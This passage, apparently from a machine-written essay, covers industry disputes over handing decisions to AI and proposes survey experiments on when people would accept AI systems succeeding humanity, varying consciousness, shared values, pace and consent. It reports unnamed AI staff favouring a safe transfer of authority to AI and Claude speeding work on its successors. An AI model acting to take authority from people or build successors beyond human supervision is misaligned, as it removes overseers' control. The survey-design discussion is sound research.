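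Anthropic is open to a similar charge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that the company made two relevant statements in the papers for its stock market listing: every Claude model speeds up work on its successor, and Claude produced more than 90% of the additions to the company's code in September. Amodei could reply that he objects to AI building its successors without meaningful human supervision, and that Anthropic still supervises Claude. He did not say how much supervision would be enough.

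All of these companies have money at stake in how the public sees them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and fell below their first-day price on the day of the dispute (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Amodei therefore had investors to reassure, while OpenAI and Meta stood to gain if customers and politicians came to see Anthropic as the company that wants AI to rule. Some AI leaders told Axios privately that they feared talk of handing decisions to AI would feed a public backlash. Handover is unpopular with Americans, so a chief executive who favoured it would have good reason not to say so.

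Public denials are therefore weak evidence of what executives privately want. Amodei replied that he has defended many unpopular views in public and would have defended this one too if he held it. His remarks on autonomous weapons make that somewhat more believable. Unnamed sources face less pressure to say what the public wants to hear, but readers cannot check whether they work for a competitor.

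Senior people at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all publicly rejected handing decisions to AI, which is the best evidence that the industry is actively debating the idea. None of the executives who spoke under their own names defended it. According to Mills, even the unnamed employees wanted AI to take over authority safely, for the benefit of people who would still be alive.

### Whether to build it at all

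Some critics think AI companies take control away from people simply by building these systems. Amodei says he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely answers that for a technology this important, any such process would start by deciding whether to build it. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," he writes. His objection applies even if Amodei sincerely wants humans to stay in charge, because the system that can replace the public's labour will already exist by the time the public has a say.

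Lovely finds support in Amodei's own timetable. In February, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, but that he would not do this today because legislatures are so slow. In September, he told CBS that he could imagine a group of democracies jointly overseeing the technology, but that arranging it would take years. He has also written that "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, powerful AI could arrive well before the institutions meant to oversee it.

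Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the harsher accusation, in a caption, that chief executives like Amodei and Altman are interested in "post-humanity" and not in humanity. Their statements during the dispute do not support this, and Lovely's objection does not depend on it.

A defender of the companies could argue that the public rarely votes on a technology before it is invented. Governments regulated the car, for example, after it was invented, and nobody held a referendum on it. This argument is less convincing if Ball is right that AI could weaken the public's bargaining power, because people might then find it harder to get the laws they want. Legislators can also act before a technology exists. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United States.

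Lovely's prediction about how people would vote is plausible but too sweeping. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, only 5% of US adults wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible, but about a third would allow it once it was shown to be safe and controllable.

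## Which features of a scenario change acceptance

Most people who defend handing the future to AI attach a condition. Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, Faggella wants the successor to be conscious, and the unnamed Anthropic employees in the Axios report wanted the transfer to be safe. A vignette experiment could show whether the public cares about the same conditions.

Four features seem especially likely to matter: whether the AI successor is conscious, whether it shares human values, how gradually it takes over, and whether people agreed to it. Psychologists have varied some of these features in other scenarios, including one about an office assistant and one about a colleague who turns out to be an AI. They measured beliefs about the AI's mind, moral concern for AI, fear of it, or support for bans. The results suggest which features could affect acceptance of a successor, but a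 person can feel concern for an AI without wanting it to take humanity's place.

### Consciousness

Anyone who would accept a successor because it would enjoy its existence has reason to insist, as Faggella does, that it be conscious.

But consciousness may make an AI successor less acceptable to people who are afraid of AI. In an episode of a podcast on machine consciousness, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, co-host Calum Chace said he often asks lay audiences whether they would prefer the first superintelligence to be conscious or a "zombie". Almost everybody chooses the zombie, he said, because a conscious one makes them think of *The Terminator*. This is his informal impression of people who chose to attend his talks, and like the 2017 question about conscious helpers, his question doesn't mention humans disappearing.

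*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that varied consciousness separately from other features. The participants, 2,702 US adults from Prolific, read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In the sentient version, Corion has moods and recently felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room, while in the other version it felt nothing.

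Three of the experiments varied autonomy, which the researchers define as the capacity to govern oneself. An autonomous Corion can turn itself on and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations. The table shows how each feature changed people's belief that AI may be harmful and their support for banning advanced kinds of AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sentience | Effect of autonomy |
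|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Not tested | More perceived harm, no clear effect on bans |
| 2 | 256 | More perceived harm, more support for bans | Not tested |
| 3 | 741 | No clear effect on harm, less support for bans | More perceived harm, no clear effect on bans |
| 4 | 1,451 | No clear effect on either | More perceived harm, no clear effect on bans |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, although the effect was small (about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first). Sentience had no consistent effect. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that participants in the second experiment assumed a sentient Corion was also autonomous. Reading about its feelings raised their ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points out of 100, so some of their apparent fear of sentience may have been fear of autonomy.

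A survey on succession could easily have the same problem. Any AI that succeeded humanity would have to act independently, but respondents might picture a conscious successor as more wilful than an unconscious one. Both versions of the scenario would need to describe the AI's independence in the same words.

Sentience and autonomy both tended to increase moral concern for AI. In the largest experiment, people showed the least concern after reading about an AI with neither feature, but reading about an AI with both did not clearly raise concern more than reading about an AI with one. The questions on concern, harm and bans were about AIs in general, so reading about one fictional assistant may have affected the answers less than reading about humanity's successor would.

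### Respondents who don't believe the AI is conscious

The Corion experiments worked partly because participants accepted the description they read. Those told that Corion was sentient rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 on average, compared with 6 among those told it was not. In other research, people were much harder to convince.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, by Lucius Caviola of the University of Cambridge and Ali Ladak of the University of Edinburgh, reports one main and four supplementary experiments with 3,455 participants in total. Caviola told PRISM that in the main experiment, more than 1,000 US adults imagined living in 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on a video call. Emma is warm and a little shy, and talks about her dreams. The participants then learned that she is an AI.

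Participants rated how far Emma has real feelings, from 0 to 100, and did the same for other beings. Humans scored close to 100 and chimpanzees a little lower. Caviola recalled an average of about 45 for an ant and about 10 for ChatGPT. Six groups read different versions of the story, most of which kept what the previous version had said and added something:

| What the version added | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
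|---|---|
| One video call | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that Emma is conscious | Between ChatGPT and an ant |
| A strong emotional bond after a year of daily contact | Slightly higher, still below an ant |
| Emma is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Just below an ant |
| A robotic body that nobody can tell from a human one | About the same as an ant |
| Emma was a human friend who had her brain cells replaced with chips, one by one | Above an ant, but closer to an ant than to a chimpanzee |

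The average participant judged an exact copy of a human brain to be slightly less capable of feeling than an ant, even when every expert vouched for the copy. Caviola also said that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle.

Telling respondents that a successor is conscious may not make them believe it, so an experiment can understate how much consciousness matters to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that believing a successor is conscious raises acceptance by 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the respondents who are told it is conscious believe it, and none of those who aren't told do, acceptance will be only 5 points higher in the first group (0.25 × 20).

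People accepted that Corion had feelings but doubted that Emma did, possibly because the text about Corion stated its feelings as facts, as a novel might, while the text about Emma reported what experts believed. Participants could have given Corion a high score just by remembering what they had read. Those who read about Emma also had to rate an ant, a chimpanzee and a human, which may have made them think harder about what real feelings are. A researcher who wants people to accept the premise should probably state it as a fact of the story, then check afterwards whether they believed it or only remembered it.

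Averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Many participants rated the more advanced versions of Emma very low, and many others rated them very high. An experiment on succession might likewise find that consciousness matters a lot to some people and not at all to others.

Beliefs may also change as people become familiar with more advanced systems. Caviola and Brad Saad surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and 51 of them estimated what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one was created, with a median forecast of 60%. Caviola warns that people who study digital minds may be unusually inclined to take them seriously. But if the forecast is even roughly right, an experiment today could greatly underestimate how much consciousness will matter to people later.

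### People who spare an AI they think cannot suffer

A researcher could try to correct for disbelief by dividing the change in acceptance by the change in belief. In the invented example, dividing 5 points by 0.25 gives the true effect of 20 points. This is sounder than comparing people who believe the premise with people who don't, because believers may like AI more for other reasons. But the calculation works only if the word "conscious" affects people's answers by changing what they believe, and an experiment on harming AI gives reason to doubt that.

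Allen, Lewis and Caviola (2025), in *Reluctance to Harm AI*, had 394 people play a three-round game with ChatGPT. In each round, they could earn a small bonus by "harming" the AI, which then described its pain vividly and begged them to stop. If they chose not to, it thanked them. Most participants remained convinced that an AI can't suffer, yet they harmed it in only 1.8 rounds on average. In a later version of the paper, *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 US participants did so in an average of 1.4 of the 3 rounds.

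The bonus was five cents a round, so refusing every time cost a participant 15 cents. According to Caviola, participants usually explained that they thought harming the AI was wrong even though it probably couldn't suffer, or that they didn't want to be the kind of person who would do it. People who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm it, which also suggests that some people refused for moral reasons. Some may have given up the money to avoid reading an unpleasant message, though.

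Throughout the game, the AI claimed to be conscious, so the results can't show how people would have treated one that made no such claim. They show that people can behave considerately towards an AI without believing that it feels anything. Respondents might similarly give a gentler answer about a "conscious" successor because the word makes rejecting it sound unkind. However, many people who would give up five cents to be kind to an AI would presumably not give up humanity's place in the world for one.

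### Shared values

A successor's values could matter to respondents for at least two reasons. A kind and honest successor would be less likely to hurt people during the transition, and one that cared about music, justice or mathematics could continue what humans had started.

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) tested how 11 features of an AI affect how wrong people think it is to harm it. Some of these features concern how well the AI behaves towards people. In a conjoint experiment, 1,163 US participants repeatedly chose which of two AIs, whose features varied at random, it would be more wrong to harm. Each participant saw seven of the features, most of which had three levels, such as cooperating with humans "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent".

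All 11 features made harming an AI seem more wrong. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from what the researchers call prosociality, which covers cooperating, making moral judgements, and recognising and expressing emotions. The researchers suggest that people often see AI as threatening and so may reserve the most concern for AIs with good intentions.

This is some reason to expect that good values would also make a successor more acceptable. But participants had to choose one AI from each pair even if they thought harming either would be fine, so the results show which AIs people favour over others, not how much they care about any of them. The effect of a human-like body could also distort surveys on succession. If one respondent pictures the successors as people with metal skin and another pictures a row of data centres, that difference could affect their answers as much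 as any description of the successors' values.

Ladak and colleagues described an AI's emotions through its behaviour because some people think an AI can't have inner experience. Participants who believed in machine feelings could infer them from the behaviour, and those who didn't could still answer. A study of succession could describe values the same way, by saying that the AI systems keep their promises and look after the last humans.

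In 2024 the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed a more demanding version of shared values, in which AI successors would preserve human characteristics. They suggested preparing these successors as insurance against a catastrophe such as runaway climate change or an unstoppable pandemic, though they don't consider replacement ideal. According to Alexandre Erler's reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, they seem to allow that the successors could be psychologically continuous with us without being conscious. Such a system would have a person's memories, beliefs and desires but no experiences.

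Erler doubts that this would preserve much of value. He thinks few of us would want to live much longer if we had to spend the extra years as unaware as a sleepwalker, even if we became brilliant at chess or finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also imagines a world where unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture but nobody is conscious of it. If the successors were conscious and had inherited our better qualities, he thinks the value of their world would be much less open to question.

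These are arguments rather than data, but a pollster could test Erler's guess about the sleepwalker. An experiment that varied both the successor's human characteristics and its consciousness could also help decide between the two positions. If the public values human characteristics for their own sake, people should find an unconscious successor with human memories and ideals more acceptable than one without them. If most people share Erler's doubts, those characteristics should make little difference unless the successor is conscious.

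Another feature to test is whether humanity would survive without the successors. In Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal, a catastrophe ends humanity and the AI systems carry on afterwards. Someone could welcome that and still be appalled by a plan to replace a healthy population. Erler points out that the effort of creating successors might be better spent on preventing extinction, so a scenario would have to state that prevention had already failed. Otherwise, people who rejected the successors might only be objecting to spending money that could have saved lives.

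### Gradual change

If AI replaced humanity over centuries, people would have time to adapt and perhaps to change their minds. But a slow replacement could also seem worse than a quick one if people never had a point at which they could recognise the danger and refuse, as in gradual disempowerment.

The effect of the pace of change is difficult to separate from the effect of killing, because a sudden replacement usually means that people die. A study could separate the two by using versions of the extinction experiment's sterilisation scenario in which nobody's life is cut short. One group could read that everybody stops having children within a year, and another that families get smaller over ten generations.

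But the slower version would also put the end of humanity much later, so respondents might mind it less only because their own grandchildren would be safe. The researcher could keep the end date the same by having the quick version start two centuries later.

The closest experimental evidence on gradual change comes from Emma's story. The version in which surgeons replaced her brain cells one at a time had the largest effect on how much feeling people attributed to her. But in that version she was also a friend since childhood, kept her memories and her biological body, and had volunteered. Any of these could account for the higher rating. The story is also about one person merging with technology, so it is weak evidence about whether people would accept a slow replacement of everybody.

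People may not become more willing to hand decisions to AI as it becomes part of daily life. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance fell for several present-day decisions. Its two survey waves asked who should decide in situations such as medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. In the later wave, far fewer people wanted an AI to decide with humans only able to intervene. The exception was hiring, where the share rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.1%.

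The survey tracked opinion over time and did not assign people to a slow or a fast change, so alarming news about AI could explain the result just as well as familiarity could. The result is still evidence against the idea that people accept whatever arrives in small steps.

### Consent

Consent matters most to people who value self-government. For them, a good successor that a company imposed on everyone could be worse than a mediocre one that people had chosen. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* also asks whether we should judge human extinction in general differently if it were "100-percent voluntary", or if a new species of humans replaced us.

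Emma agreed to her operation and confirmed at each step that she still felt the same, but her case involves only one person's consent. Many people would presumably let a friend make that choice but object if a government made it for the whole population. A direct test would have to compare a replacement that people chose with one imposed on them.

The simplest design is to tell half of the participants that humanity voted for the replacement, and the other half that a few companies decided on it. But a vote is also evidence about the outcome. If billions of people studied the plan and approved it, the successor is probably safe and the last generations are probably content. Respondents might therefore prefer the version with the vote even if they cared nothing for democracy. The researcher could reduce this problem by telling both groups that things turned out equally well for the last humans.

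"Humanity voted for it" also doesn't specify how many people voted against, or whether later generations could reverse the decision. An experiment could compare a narrow majority with unanimous agreement, or a reversible decision with an irreversible one. If only unanimous agreement raised acceptance, a real referendum probably wouldn't reassure people.

### Testing the features together

Researchers could vary all four features at once in a factorial design. If each feature has two levels, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible scenarios:

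- Consciousness: The AI systems have experiences, or they have none.
- Values: They care about the things humans care about, or they have aims of their own.
- Pace: The change takes ten generations, or people stop having children within a year.
- Consent: People voted for the change, or a few companies decided on it.

Each participant reads one scenario, chosen at random, and says whether the outcome would be acceptable. The effect of a feature is the difference in average acceptance between its two levels. For consciousness, for example, the researchers would compare average acceptance in the eight scenarios with conscious successors to that in the other eight. The other three features occur equally often in both groups, so their effects cancel out on average.

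The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For a comparison between two percentages, the approximate number of people per level is

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who would accept the replacement without the feature, and d is the rise the researchers hope to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of size d. In an invented example where acceptance rises from 20% to 25%, p is 0.2 and d is 0.05. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 people per level and 2,000 in total.

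Only about 125 people would read each scenario, but every participant would help to measure all four effects. Four separate experiments with the same precision would need 8,000 people in total.

The effect of one feature might also depend on another, as Erler's argument suggests. The next table, also with invented percentages, shows how acceptance could look if people cared whether a successor was conscious only when it had humane values.

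| | Aims of its own | Humane values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not conscious | 18% | 22% | 20% |
| Conscious | 18% | 32% | 25% |

Consciousness raises acceptance by 10 points when the AI has humane values but has no effect when it doesn't, so the average effect of 5 points describes neither case. A study with 2,000 people would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point interaction, it would need about 8,000 people.

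Some combinations of features may not make sense to respondents. For example, it is hard to describe an AI that seized power against everyone's wishes as sharing human values. This is one reason for a scenario to have companies impose the change instead of the AI. Respondents might still wonder why an AI that shares human values would cooperate with the companies.

Acceptance also depends on whether a scenario says a feature is absent or just doesn't mention it. In an experiment reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a tech company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, then rated their support for the project. Among the AI researchers, 54% supported it when the text did not mention safeguards, 56% when it said there were safeguards, and 22% when it said there were none.

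People seem to have assumed that safeguards existed unless they read otherwise. They may make similar assumptions about a successor, so a scenario that doesn't mention consent could get much the same answers as one that describes a vote, or one that describes a takeover. Adding a third version for each feature, one that doesn't mention it, would show what people assume. With 1,000 people for each of the three versions, the study would need about 3,000 participants.

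A fifth feature, based on Lavazza and Vilaça's idea of successors as insurance, could be whether humanity dies out from another cause or gives way to the AI systems when it could have survived. With two levels for every feature, this would double the number of scenarios to 32, with about 63 readers each. The original 2,000 people would still be enough to measure each feature's average effect, because half of them would read each level.
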